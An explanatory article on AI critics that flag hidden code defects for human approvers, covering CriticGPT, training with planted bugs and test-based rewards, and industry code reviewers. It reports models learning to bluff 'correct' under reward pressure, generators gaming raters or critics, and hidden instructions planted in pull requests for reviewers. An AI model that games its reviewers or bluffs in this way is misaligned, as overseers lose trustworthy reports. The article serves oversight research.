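# AI critics that point out hidden defects before a person approves the work

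## What is an AI critic, and what does a person miss without one?

An AI critic is a model that reads a piece of work and points out defects in it to the approver, the person who decides whether to accept the work. The work is usually computer code, and it is usually written by another model, called the generator. The critic writes a critique, which usually consists of several comments, each tied to a passage of the work. A critic that comments on code changes in a software team's normal workflow is called an AI reviewer. The approver may be a rater, whom an AI company pays to judge model output, or a developer who reviews a colleague's change.

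The case for critics depends on defects being easier to confirm than to find. Finding a bug in unfamiliar code can take an hour, while confirming one that somebody has already pointed out may take a minute. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) makes this a key assumption, and it holds well in the best-known example.

### A check that passes its tests

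The example began as an exercise. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, asked people to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, later put the same task to OpenAI's GPT-4 and passed the answer to CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI had built from a model of the same family. Reduced to its core, GPT-4's check looked like this:

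```python
full = os.path.abspath(path)
if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError
```

The first line uses `abspath` to make the path absolute and remove any `..` steps, which mean "go up one directory". The next line raises an error unless the path begins with `/safedir`. `startswith()` only compares text, so the check can accept a file outside that directory, even though it seems to do what the task asks. For example, `/safedir_evil/x` is already absolute and contains no `..`, so `abspath` leaves it unchanged. It also begins with `/safedir`, so it passes the check, and the function opens a file in a different directory with a similar name.

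| Path requested | Path after `abspath` | What the function does | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/subdir/myfile.txt` | unchanged | opens it | open it |
| `/etc/passwd` | unchanged | refuses | refuse |
| `/safedir/../etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | refuses | refuse |
| `/safedir_evil/x` | unchanged | opens it | refuse |
| `/safedir/link`, which redirects to `/etc/passwd` | unchanged | opens it | refuse |

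The usage example in GPT-4's answer requests the path in the top row. An approver who runs it sees a message that the file opened successfully. A more suspicious approver tries the obvious attacks, `/etc/passwd` and the `..` trick, and the function blocks both. Most people would approve the code at this point. To find the remaining failures, an approver has to think of trying a neighbouring directory with a longer name, or a symbolic link (an entry that redirects to another place on the disk), and nothing in the successful tests suggests either.

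CriticGPT commented on the `startswith()` line that users could bypass the check with symbolic links or similarly named directories, and recommended `os.path.commonpath` or something more robust. `commonpath` compares whole directory names. For `/safedir_evil/x` and `/safedir` it returns `/`, the only part they share, so a check built on it would reject the path. An approver who reads this comment can confirm the flaw by trying one input.

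The named function fixes only one of the two problems in the comment, though. `commonpath` also works on text alone and does not follow symbolic links, so the path in the bottom row would still open if the approver made only that change. The code would have to resolve the links first, with `os.path.realpath`.

Experienced programmers make this mistake in released software too. NIST's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes it in a file server that gives AI models access to documents. The server allowed access to files whose paths shared a prefix with an allowed directory. Python's own library has a function, `os.path.commonprefix`, that compares paths character by character. Seth Larson (2026) writes in *Deprecate confusing APIs like os.path.commonprefix()* that it has confused users since 1991 and caused security problems even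 in code written to prevent them. The Python documentation now lists it as deprecated.

In the experiment that introduced the task, OpenAI's older Codex model often produced the same prefix check without first cleaning up the path. One participant asked for a function that refused files outside `/safedir`, got one that tested the opening characters, and used it unchanged. Only four of the 33 people with the assistant (12%) wrote a secure solution, compared with four of the 14 without it (29%). The gap deserves little weight because these numbers are small and an analysis that adjusted for background found no clear effect on this task. Among people with the assistant, those whose `/safedir` answers were insecure trusted it more, with an average rating of 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those whose answers were secure.

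### Latent defects

The `/safedir` flaw is a latent defect, meaning a fault that is present at approval but causes harm later, rarely or to someone else. Such defects can be functional bugs, security flaws or maintainability problems, and they stay hidden for different reasons.

A functional bug makes the program do the wrong thing under conditions that the approver did not try. McAleese and colleagues give the example of a function that should build a list of n separate empty lists, using `[[]] * n`. The result looks correct when printed, but Python has made one inner list and n references to it, so an item added to one list appears in all of them. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* shows a bug that occurs in rarer circumstances. A loop that retries a request to another service may never stop if the service replies "too many requests" without giving a waiting time.

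In ordinary use nobody requests `/safedir_evil/x`, so the program could run for years without a complaint. The security flaw still matters, because an attacker looks for exactly the input that honest users never send.

Maintainability problems don't affect how a program behaves, but they make its code harder to change. Suppose the generator had pasted the `/safedir` check into six functions instead of writing it once. Every test would give the same result. But if somebody later repaired the check in only five places, the sixth copy would still contain a security flaw that the team believed it had fixed. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Murphy-Hill (2026) drew on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company. The study found that AI-assisted authoring burdens reviewers with more and larger changes, potentially leaving technical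 debt.

### Two places where a person says yes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters approve work by comparing different answers to the same request, as OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains. A reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the generator is then trained to produce answers that the reward model predicts raters will prefer.

Suppose a rater compares GPT-4's `/safedir` function with a clumsier-looking one that resolves the path properly, and prefers GPT-4's because it looks tidier. Training on that preference moves the generator a little towards prefix checks. Perhaps nobody ever runs or attacks this copy of the code, so no failure exposes the mistaken rating. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gave this danger as a reason for building critics, warning that models may learn to produce outputs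 that look good to people but contain errors that people systematically overlook. CriticGPT later found hundreds of errors in training answers that raters had marked "flawless".

Developers approve work through pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted for review before anyone merges them into the shared code. The harm from a missed defect appears late and often affects someone other than the approver, such as the engineer on call when a retry loop starts spinning or the customer whose files an attacker reads. By then, the project's history contains passing tests and an approval.

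The harmful part can be tiny. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine and would have broken the service's authentication. An AI reviewer flagged it before the merge, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone. The defect may also lie outside the lines under review. On a change to the open-source project TrueNAS, the same reviewer pointed out an older bug in neighbouring code that silently wiped a cache of encryption keys at every sync. An approver who reads only what has changed has no particular reason to look there. (Both cases come from the company that sells the reviewer, which naturally picked good ones.)

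Approvers also have less time for each line. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, the amount of code per change grew by 106% over a year and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer produced about three times as much code. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor of AI reviewers sponsored the survey.

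In both settings, people approve the work before a hidden defect causes harm, so researchers can't count the missed defects from approvals alone. They have to start from known defects, either ones they planted or ones somebody found later.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a critic reads 100 short functions. Forty contain exactly one real defect each, and sixty are correct. The critic writes 50 comments, with no more than one false report on any function (the numbers are invented):

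| Comments | On the 40 defective functions | On the 60 correct functions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point to the real defect | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Report a defect that does not exist | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| True but too minor to matter | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| All comments | 35 | 15 | 50 |

Recall is the share of real defects that the critic points out, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Precision is the share of its comments that point to real defects, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of correct work that the critic flags as defective, here 9 of 60, or 15%. A hallucinated bug is a reported defect that does not exist, and a nitpick is a true comment that is too minor to be worth the reader's time. Counting nitpicks as correct comments raises the precision in the same table to 76%, so it helps to check whether a published figure was calculated that way.

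Precision also depends on how common defects are. If the same critic reviews 100 functions, only four of them defective, it finds three of the four and raises about 14 false alarms on the 96 correct ones. Roughly one report in six is then real, even before counting the nitpicks. A test set full of bugs can therefore make a critic look more precise than it will be on mostly correct code.

CriticGPT's critiques contain all of these elements. Besides commenting on `startswith()`, its critique of the `/safedir` code complained that the function opens files only for reading and prints error details. McAleese and colleagues concede that CriticGPT overstated the severity of these other issues. It also missed that GPT-4's usage example announces success even when the file does not exist, because the function catches that error and returns nothing.

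As an example of a hallucinated bug, the same paper shows a critique of some encryption code and notes that at least one of the comments is false, without identifying which. The false comment is probably the claim that the preferred import name for the package `pycryptodome` is `Cryptodome`. The package is actually imported as `Crypto`, and a related package uses `Cryptodome`. The comment beside it, that the code discards the tag that would reveal tampering, is correct. A rater who didn't know these packages would find the two comments equally convincing.

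Nitpicks are harder to define because there is no clear line between them and maintainability problems. One of McAleese and colleagues' examples is a complaint that the function name `n_lists` is not very descriptive. That is a nitpick in a throwaway script, but the name might be worth fixing in a library that hundreds of people use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook may be better left alone.

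Published measures do not always match these definitions. The raters who judged CriticGPT marked, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a critique contained at least one "fake problem", so a critique with one invented problem and a critique with five could score the same. In daily use nobody has a full list of the real defects, so recall can't be measured. Companies instead use the addressed rate, the share of a reviewer's comments after which the author changes the code. This measures how authors respond to the comments, which is related to, but not the same as, whether the comments are right.

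### Informing a person, grading alone, correcting alone

A model can spot defects without reporting them. Saunders and colleagues distinguish tasks by their inputs and outputs. Critique takes a question and an answer and produces a description of a flaw. Discrimination takes the same pair but produces only a yes or no on whether the answer contains flaws. Refinement produces a new answer. In one of their examples, a model had summarised the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the setting is a video game, and the refined summary placed the kingdom in Minecraft.

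Of these outputs, only the critique gives an approver something to check. If the approver were told only that the `/safedir` function is unsafe, they would have to trust that verdict or look for the flaw alone. An unexplained rewrite would replace one piece of unread code with another. McAleese and colleagues make the same distinction between self-correction, which tries to improve the answer, and oversight, which tries to improve a person's judgement of it.

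What makes a critic good depends on its purpose. Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checks when a model grades code during training, because a missed error matters more than a false alarm. When a critic reviews code for developers, false alarms matter more, because people bypass a tool that raises too many. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a team can rely too much on the critic and start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. That would be especially unwise where the generator and critic share a blind spot, a kind of defect that the generator introduces and the critic misses. At OpenAI, the generator and critic are the same underlying model with different tasks.

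Whether the critic advises a person or makes the decision itself is a matter of policy. When Anthropic introduced its reviewer, it said that approval is "still a human call". In the survey that Kerner describes, 47% said that their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, but this figure doesn't show how often a person also reads the code.

### From summaries to whole repositories

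OpenAI's critics of June 2022 commented on summaries of stories and articles, a task that people could judge unaided in about ten minutes. CriticGPT applied the method to code in June 2024, but it reviewed short answers and did not support changes across several files. A critic that sees only one file can find the security hole in the `/safedir` function but can't tell whether another file passes it paths from untrusted users.

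By December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues had described a reviewer that could search the whole repository, run code, and comment on every pull request inside OpenAI. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that AI reviewed nearly every pull request at the company, and GitHub said its Copilot reviewer accounted for more than one in five code reviews on its platform. In November 2026, Anthropic launched a beta of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub (Smith, 2026, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*). The same month, InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) described how Anthropic's Claude Code team combines automated checks and AI reviews with human approval that depends on the risk of the change.

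## How are AI critics trained, and how do current AI code reviewers work?

Early critics learned by imitating human critiques. Saunders and colleagues paid people to critique a model's summaries, then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on those critiques. They repeated this in rounds so that people critiqued answers from recent versions of the model. The same model also learned to judge whether an answer contains any flaw and whether a given critique is valid and helpful. Because the model produced a critique whenever asked, even of a perfect answer, the first judgement could be used to decide whether to ask for a critique, and the second to decide whether to keep it.

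A model trained by imitation gets no credit for noticing a flaw that the people who wrote its examples missed. On some toy tasks, Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem by writing programs that produced correct critiques. If the model added two six-digit numbers wrongly, the program identified a wrong digit and gave the right one. Nobody knows how to write such a program for bugs in general. For CriticGPT, OpenAI instead had people insert bugs into code, so that the location of each inserted bug was known.

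### Planting bugs on purpose

McAleese and colleagues call this step tampering. A rater took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had found it in code review. In the `[[]] * n` example from the previous section, the original answer built the separate lists correctly, and the rater replaced that line with the faulty one.

To check that the bug was hard enough to find, the rater then ran an existing critic on the code three times. If the critic caught the bug every time, the rater had to insert a subtler one. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but it still made the bugs noticeably subtler. OpenAI also gave raters a newer critic twice during data collection, so they tested many of the later bugs against an early version of CriticGPT.

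After that, the pipeline is much like ordinary RLHF. The same rater compared four critiques of the damaged code, three from models and one based on their own description of the bug. They scored each critique on whether it caught the planted bug, missed anything serious, or contained nitpicks or invented problems, and also gave it an overall rating. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then trained the critic with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO samples outputs and adjusts the model in small steps towards those that score well. When CriticGPT writes a critique, a search method called Force Sampling Beam Search picks the best of 28 samples and can favour longer or shorter critiques.

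Models produce plenty of bugs by themselves, but planting bugs in working code makes critiques easier to rank. On ordinary code, a rater may be unable to tell a true comment from a false one, as with the encryption code in the previous section. The rater also can't know about bugs that every critique missed, and may end up preferring the critique that reads better. Many answers contain no serious bug, so comparing critiques of them teaches the critic little. A planted bug gives the rater one definite thing to check, which is whether the critique mentions it. Raters agreed with each other more when they had a description of a known bug. The known bug doesn't help them judge the critique's other comments, though, so an invented problem remains as hard to recognise as before.

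To test how much tampering mattered, McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on comparisons of code that had not been tampered with. These critics did far worse, both on planted bugs and on bugs that raters had caught in ordinary ChatGPT answers. GPT-4 graded these results by imitating the human raters, and the paper gives no human scores for this comparison. The researchers suspect that raters disagreed more without a known bug, which produced a worse reward model.

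The paper also compares the benefit of critic training with that of using a larger model. OpenAI trained critics from models whose pretraining compute ranged from about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's to the full amount. (Pretraining is the initial, expensive phase, in which a model learns to predict text.) Larger models missed fewer planted bugs even without critic training. If that trend continued, a model without critic training would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and it applies to planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT trained on.

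CriticGPT's advantage was less clear on bugs that raters had caught in ordinary answers. Without the search method, it could be less comprehensive than the production version of ChatGPT, which had much more training. But it had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that planted bugs differ from the mistakes models make, and suggested that models might learn to plant more realistic ones. Researchers have since tried this, mainly to train models that repair code. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one model learns both to inject bugs into a repository and to fix them. With a simple prompt, its bugs became superficial one-line changes. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) reports that when a bug only has to make some test fail, the bugs can drift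 away from anything a programmer would write, whereas human raters have some idea of what a plausible mistake looks like. The method therefore ties its bugs to a reference collection.

### Rewards from running the code

Much of the work published in 2025 and 2026 replaces the human ranking with the results of running code. The simplest version scores only the critic's final judgement. In *Critique-Coder* (2025), a model reads a solution, writes a critique and ends with a judgement, earning a reward of 1 if the judgement is right and 0 otherwise.

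*SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) applies a similar rule to much longer work. Its critic reads the full record of a coding agent's attempt to fix a reported problem, including every file opened and every command run, and judges whether the attempt succeeded. In the first stage of training, a stronger model, GPT-5.5, compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem and explained what had made the difference, and the critic learned to imitate such explanations. The second stage was reinforcement learning on a much larger set of attempts without explanations, in which the critic received +1 when its verdict matched the unit test results and −1 when it did not.

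The paper's headline result is a rise in accuracy from 57% to 66% and then to 78%. About two thirds of the test attempts had succeeded, however, so a critic that always answered "success" would also have scored 66%. The published counts allow a more useful comparison:

| Critic | Accuracy | Failed attempts flagged | Successful attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "success" | 66% | 0% | 0% |
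| Before training | 57% | under 1% | under 1% |
| After imitation | 66% | 62% | 33% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 64% | 15% |

Before training, the critic almost never reported a failure. After imitation learning, it did report failures, but it also raised many false alarms. Reinforcement learning then halved the false alarms but hardly improved recall, and the final critic still missed more than a third of the failed attempts.

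In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) examined which parts of this kind of training matter. They collected 4,903 programming-contest problems, had several models write solutions, and ran the solutions against about 25 tests per problem. In each exercise, the critic received two to five solutions, exactly one of which passed every test, and earned a point for picking that one without running any code.

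How much each part helped depended on the model's size. The smallest critic, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), needed to learn from its own fresh attempts. It averaged 44% this way, but only 21% when it learned from a fixed set of examples collected in advance, which is worse than the roughly 32% that guessing would give. The same change lowered the average of a 14-billion-parameter critic less, from 81% to 74%. The larger critic gained more from writing out long reasoning before it answered. But even its best version fell from 88% to 67% when the wrong solutions were nearly right, passing between 70% and 90% of the tests. A real reviewer has a harder job still, because it usually sees only one piece of code, with no guarantee of a correct alternative to compare it with.

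### What a test can't reward

Scoring a critic's verdict against tests has two weaknesses. The critic can earn full marks with a worthless explanation, as long as its final yes or no is right. The tests can also miss a defect, which is the more serious weakness when defects are latent. If the tests for the `/safedir` function cover only requests that it handles correctly, then under Hu and Chong's rule a critic would lose a point for correctly reporting the neighbouring-directory flaw and gain one for approving the function.

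Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that errors of this kind are persistent. A test suite with a gap accepts the same wrong programs every time they appear. Random errors tend to cancel out over a long training run, but a gap in the tests keeps reinforcing the same mistakes.

A better reward requires the critic to give evidence of the bug. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) describes an experiment in which the critic reads a short Python function and answers either CORRECT or BUGGY. If it answers BUGGY, it must supply an input on which the function fails. A program runs that input through both the function and a correct reference version, and confirms the bug if the results differ. Under this rule, a critic that supplied `/safedir_evil/x` would earn the reward even if no existing test covered that input.

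The answer CORRECT is harder to reward, since no test can prove that a program has no bugs. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded it without any check, to see when a model would learn to give it for buggy programs. If an unchecked CORRECT earns *b*, a confirmed counterexample earns *r*, and the critic's counterexamples work with probability *p*, then on a buggy program, reporting the bug earns *p* × *r* on average, while answering CORRECT always earns *b*. The model should therefore keep reporting bugs when *p* × *r* is larger than *b*. One of the two coding models started with a *p* of about 0.74, so *r* had to be at least 1.36 times *b*.

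This rule held up fairly well. No run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing on nearly everything, although runs just above it sometimes came close before recovering. Early in training, correct programs push the model towards answering CORRECT for every program, because that is the right answer for them.

Raising the reward for reporting bugs doesn't keep helping, though. When *p* × *r* was three times *b*, both coding models called about half of all correct programs buggy. A critic's false alarms can therefore result directly from the relative rewards its trainers chose. On a logic task in the same paper, a model that had learned to bluff stopped reporting the problem, but a simple statistical readout could still find the right answer in its internal activations. These were small models on short problems, and nobody has published a comparable measurement for a commercial reviewer.

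Critics can also write their evidence as a test. In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read a bug report and write a test for the behaviour it describes. Training rewarded a test only if it failed on the buggy code and passed on a known good fix, with a larger reward if it also accepted other correct fixes and rejected wrong ones. The share of tests that met the basic requirement rose from 22% to 62%. Such a test is close to an ideal comment for an approver because they can run it. But the untrained model's tests made a separate repair model perform worse, since a test can be wrong if the critic misreads the bug report.

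In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a critic comments on a solution, a fixed generator revises the solution using the comments, and the critic earns a reward if the revision passes the tests. Unlike a reward for the verdict alone, this reward depends partly on what the comments say. But because the comments are used by a model, "Start again from scratch" might earn the reward without naming any defect. A person deciding whether to approve the code would learn little from that comment.

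All these rewards require tests or a correct version to compare against, which a new pull request rarely has. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead trained a critic on records of developers working with the coding agent OpenHands. They measured success by code survival, the share of the agent's lines still present in the final merged change. Only 4% of about 150,000 pieces of work had this measurement, so the critic also learned to predict 24 signs of trouble in the records, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user.

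Critics trained only on benchmark problems did no better than chance at predicting these real outcomes. Nearly all the results above come from benchmarks, so they may not carry over to real work. Code survival is also an imperfect measure, because code can survive when nobody notices its defects. The `/safedir` function, for example, would probably have survived its merge untouched.

How companies train the reviewers they sell is less clear. Trębacz and colleagues report that dedicated training improved OpenAI's reviewer, but they don't describe the reward. They warn against using the same critic to train a code generator and to review its code for people, because the generator may learn to get the critic's approval in ways that make its code harder to review. Companies disclose more about what their reviewers do when a pull request arrives.

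### From a changed line to a comment

Suppose a pull request adds GPT-4's `/safedir` function to a web service. The AI reviewer starts with the diff, a list of the lines the change adds and removes. In *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare describes how it cleans up this input. Its system discards files that people don't write by hand, such as lists of exact package versions, so that the reviewer doesn't waste comments on them. It also strips certain tags from the description of the change, because an author could use them to give the reviewer hidden instructions.

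The reviewer then searches the repository for code that the change affects or depends on. It may find that web users can supply the path, or that every caller chooses from a fixed list of file names, in which case nobody can currently exploit the flaw. The diff alone doesn't show which is true. Cloudflare first tried just putting the diff into a prompt and asking for bugs. The model reported syntax errors that didn't exist and suggested adding error handling to functions that already had it.

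Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two approaches more formally. The models reviewed recent changes to popular open-source projects, and people judged their comments. With only the diff and a default prompt, GPT-5 found many important problems but raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more of the critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. GPT-5-Codex, which was trained specifically to review code, made even fewer incorrect or unimportant comments. The researchers report the effect of repository access and code execution together, so their result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

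Next, the reviewer needs a hypothesis specific enough to test, such as "a request for `/safedir_evil/x` will return a file" rather than "path handling may be unsafe." Designers disagree about how many hypotheses to encourage. Cloudflare gives each of its specialist agents a list of things not to report, such as theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions, and considers this the most valuable part of the prompt. By contrast, *Building a better Bugbot* says that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used to restrain the model behind its reviewer, Bugbot, but now tells it to investigate anything suspicious and relies on tools to filter out mistakes.

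Running the code is the most direct way to filter out false alarms. The reviewer can create a directory called `/safedir_evil`, put a file in it and call the function. If the file opens, the flaw is real. A reviewer checking for the `..` trick could also try it, find that the function rejects the path, and drop the comment before anyone had to read it.

A reviewer that can run code doesn't always do so. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of plausible but wrong changes. At the low effort setting, Opus ran no test in 23 of 90 reviews and Sonnet ran none in 34. OpenAI found that even a small budget let its reviewer recover a large share of known serious problems, and that a bigger budget mostly reduced false alarms. This roughly fits the idea that a model can often suspect a bug quickly but needs time to check it. But the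 known problems in OpenAI's study came from an earlier reviewer's comments, so the study could not count any new problems found with the extra time.

This kind of check also works poorly for some bugs. Cloudflare says its reviewers regularly struggle with race conditions, which appear only when two operations overlap in a particular way.

### Filtering and ranking

Several agents may have reported the same flaw in different words, and some of the remaining reports will be speculative. At Cloudflare, a coordinating agent merges duplicates, drops weak findings and checks uncertain ones against the source code. It runs on the most capable models the company uses, while cheaper models do much of the searching for defects.

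Early versions of Bugbot ran several passes over the same change, with its parts in a different order each time, and kept only the problems that turned up in several passes. This voting removes errors that the model makes occasionally, but not errors that come from misreading the code the same way each time.

*CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2026) proposes filtering review comments by testing how they respond to repairs. For example, adding a missing check should make a comment about its absence false, while renaming a variable elsewhere should make no difference. The system scores a comment before and after both kinds of edit and treats it as more reliable if only the relevant repair changes the score. It distinguished defective code from its repaired version in 77% of matched pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The score is useful, but a team that relied on it alone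 would still see many mistakes.

Ranking findings by severity determines what the approver reads first. The `/safedir` flaw should come above a complaint about a variable name, especially in a long review that the approver may not finish. Anthropic's documentation describes three labels: one for bugs to fix before merging, one for minor issues, and one for bugs that were already in the code before the change. The last label matters because an author may reasonably want to fix an old bug separately. Teams can also write their own rules, such as a limit of five minor comments per review or a requirement that any claim about behaviour cite a specific line.

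### Separate agents for searching and checking

Anthropic's code reviewer runs several agents in parallel to examine the change and the surrounding code, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks the possible problems they find against the code's actual behavior. The system merges duplicates, ranks the remaining problems, and posts comments on the relevant lines with a summary.

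Parallel search is meant to improve recall, since an agent looking only for security flaws is less likely to stop after finding a logic error. Verification is meant to restore precision, because seven agents will produce more false reports than one. It also means that the agent that proposed a bug doesn't make the final decision on whether it exists. Anthropic has not published a test of this design against a single agent with the same amount of compute, so it's hard to say how much of the benefit comes from dividing the work rather than from using more compute.

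In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI code reviews took about 20 minutes and cost $15–25 on average, with larger changes costing more. A team that requests a new review after every update to a pull request pays each time. Cloudflare, whose system also uses specialists and a coordinator, reported an average cost of $1.19 and a median time of 3 minutes and 39 seconds. Part of the difference comes from matching the effort to the change. If a change has ten lines or fewer and touches nothing related to security, Cloudflare normally uses just one general reviewer and the coordinator, at an average cost of 20 cents.

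Unlike Anthropic's system, Cloudflare's can approve or block a change itself. Developers who need to override it write "break glass" in a comment.

Once a reviewer is in use, developers' reactions become another source of feedback. Anthropic attaches thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to every comment and uses the counts to tune the system. When a change is merged, Cursor uses a model to check which of Bugbot's reported problems the author fixed. Cursor used the share fixed, called the addressed rate, to judge about 40 major experiments, which raised the rate from about 52% to over 70%. Cursor later reported a rate of 78% on public repositories in Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*.

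None of this feedback covers the bugs that a reviewer fails to mention.

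## Do raters find more defects when they see an AI critique?

Researchers test this by giving the same work to people who see an AI critique and people who don't. In two influential OpenAI experiments, one on summaries in 2022 and one on code in 2024, people who saw critiques reported more flaws. OpenAI's researchers also tested whether critiques helped people choose the better of two answers, as raters do in RLHF, and found no reliable improvement.

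### Flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues gave each rater a passage of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, a question about one aspect of it, and a summary meant to answer the question. Raters had to list as many different flaws in the summary as possible and rate it from 1 to 7, with 7 meaning perfect. They had no time limit, but the researchers told them to read only as much of the passage as necessary.

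Half the raters worked alone, and the other half saw up to eight critiques from a model, with the most promising ones first. These raters could copy a critique into their own list with one click and then edit it. Each question had three summaries: one from the same model that wrote the critiques, one that a person wrote honestly, and one in which that person had deliberately hidden a serious flaw. Six raters worked on each question, two for each summary, one with critiques and one without. None had seen the passage before.

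Raters with critiques found about 50% more flaws, and the number rose for all three kinds of summary.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's summaries | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Misleading summaries in which raters found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid (misleading summaries) | 73% | 71% |
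| Valid flaws per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

On an ordinary summary, a rater who believes every suggestion will report more flaws whether or not they are real. The misleading summaries allow a better test, because the person who hid the flaw could check whether a rater had found it and also judged whether the other reported flaws were valid. The share judged valid hardly changed when raters saw critiques, so the increase didn't come from raters accepting bad suggestions. Even with critiques, raters missed the hidden flaw in 55% of the misleading summaries.

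The number of minor flaws that raters found rose most, and raters noticed more missing information than false statements. They also found more major and critical flaws. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a less encouraging controlled study with expert developers, in which AI reviews increased only the number of low-severity defects found.

Raters with critiques relied heavily on the model's suggestions. They copied about as many flaws from the model as unaided raters found in total, and they edited only 15% of the ones they copied. Since they reported about 50% more flaws overall, they must have written only about half as many of their own as unaided raters did. The totals are consistent with the model having already named the flaws they would have found, but the raters could also have searched less carefully once they had a list.

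Reading the critiques added almost no time. In an earlier version of the experiment, raters working alone spent 6.3 minutes on a summary and found 0.74 flaws on average. With four critiques they spent 5.8 minutes and found 1.06, and with eight they spent 6.3 minutes and found 1.31. But Saunders and colleagues considered the task easy for people and warned that the benefit might not carry over to harder work.

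### Bugs in code

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on harder work. Their raters came from the pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. They could decline a task but did so only 4% of the time.

The researchers compared critiques written by a rater alone, by CriticGPT alone, and by a rater who started with CriticGPT's critique. Other raters from the same pool then scored critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who had written them. These scorers had a description of a known bug in the code.

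Raters had planted some of the known bugs, and the rest were natural bugs in ChatGPT's answers that someone had already found. The planted bugs were more severe and harder to find, but they weren't a model's real mistakes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the bugs that matter most when people approve code, which are natural bugs that people tend to miss.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than raters did alone, and the raters who scored the critiques preferred CriticGPT's to human ones more than 80% of the time. For naturally occurring bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's in 63% of comparisons.

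McAleese and colleagues examined the human critiques to see why they did worse. The main reason was that people working alone wrote fewer comments. Raters also lacked knowledge of particular Python libraries, and some of the planted bugs were difficult. The researchers think some programmers could surely beat CriticGPT, but the comparison matters because OpenAI used these raters' judgements for training.

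### What a person adds to the critic

With CriticGPT's help, raters wrote much more comprehensive critiques than they did alone, meaning they left out fewer clear and severe problems. But these joint critiques were only about as comprehensive as the ones CriticGPT wrote by itself. On natural bugs, the raters who scored the critiques preferred the joint critique to the unaided one in 60% of comparisons and CriticGPT's own critique to the unaided one in 63%, a difference within the margin of error.

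Critiques that people wrote with CriticGPT contained fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own critiques, but more than critiques people wrote alone.

Both results make sense given how raters used the critique. OpenAI pre-filled the form with CriticGPT's comments, and raters commonly kept a comment unchanged or deleted it. They edited comments or added new ones less often.

Suppose CriticGPT writes four comments, of which two describe real bugs, one is a nitpick and one describes a hallucinated bug. A rater who deletes the comment about the hallucinated bug makes the critique more accurate but no more comprehensive. The rater can make it more comprehensive only by adding a serious bug that CriticGPT missed. The joint critiques were no less comprehensive than CriticGPT's, so raters did not delete many real bugs by mistake. Shortening CriticGPT's critiques also removed false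 alarms, but it lost more real bugs than the raters' editing did.

The improvement in accuracy may be smaller than it looks, because raters from the same pool edited and scored the critiques. Editors delete the comments that look false to them, which are the ones scorers would also have caught. If neither the editor nor the scorer knows the `Cryptodome` package, the editor will keep the false comment about it and the scorer won't mark it as false.

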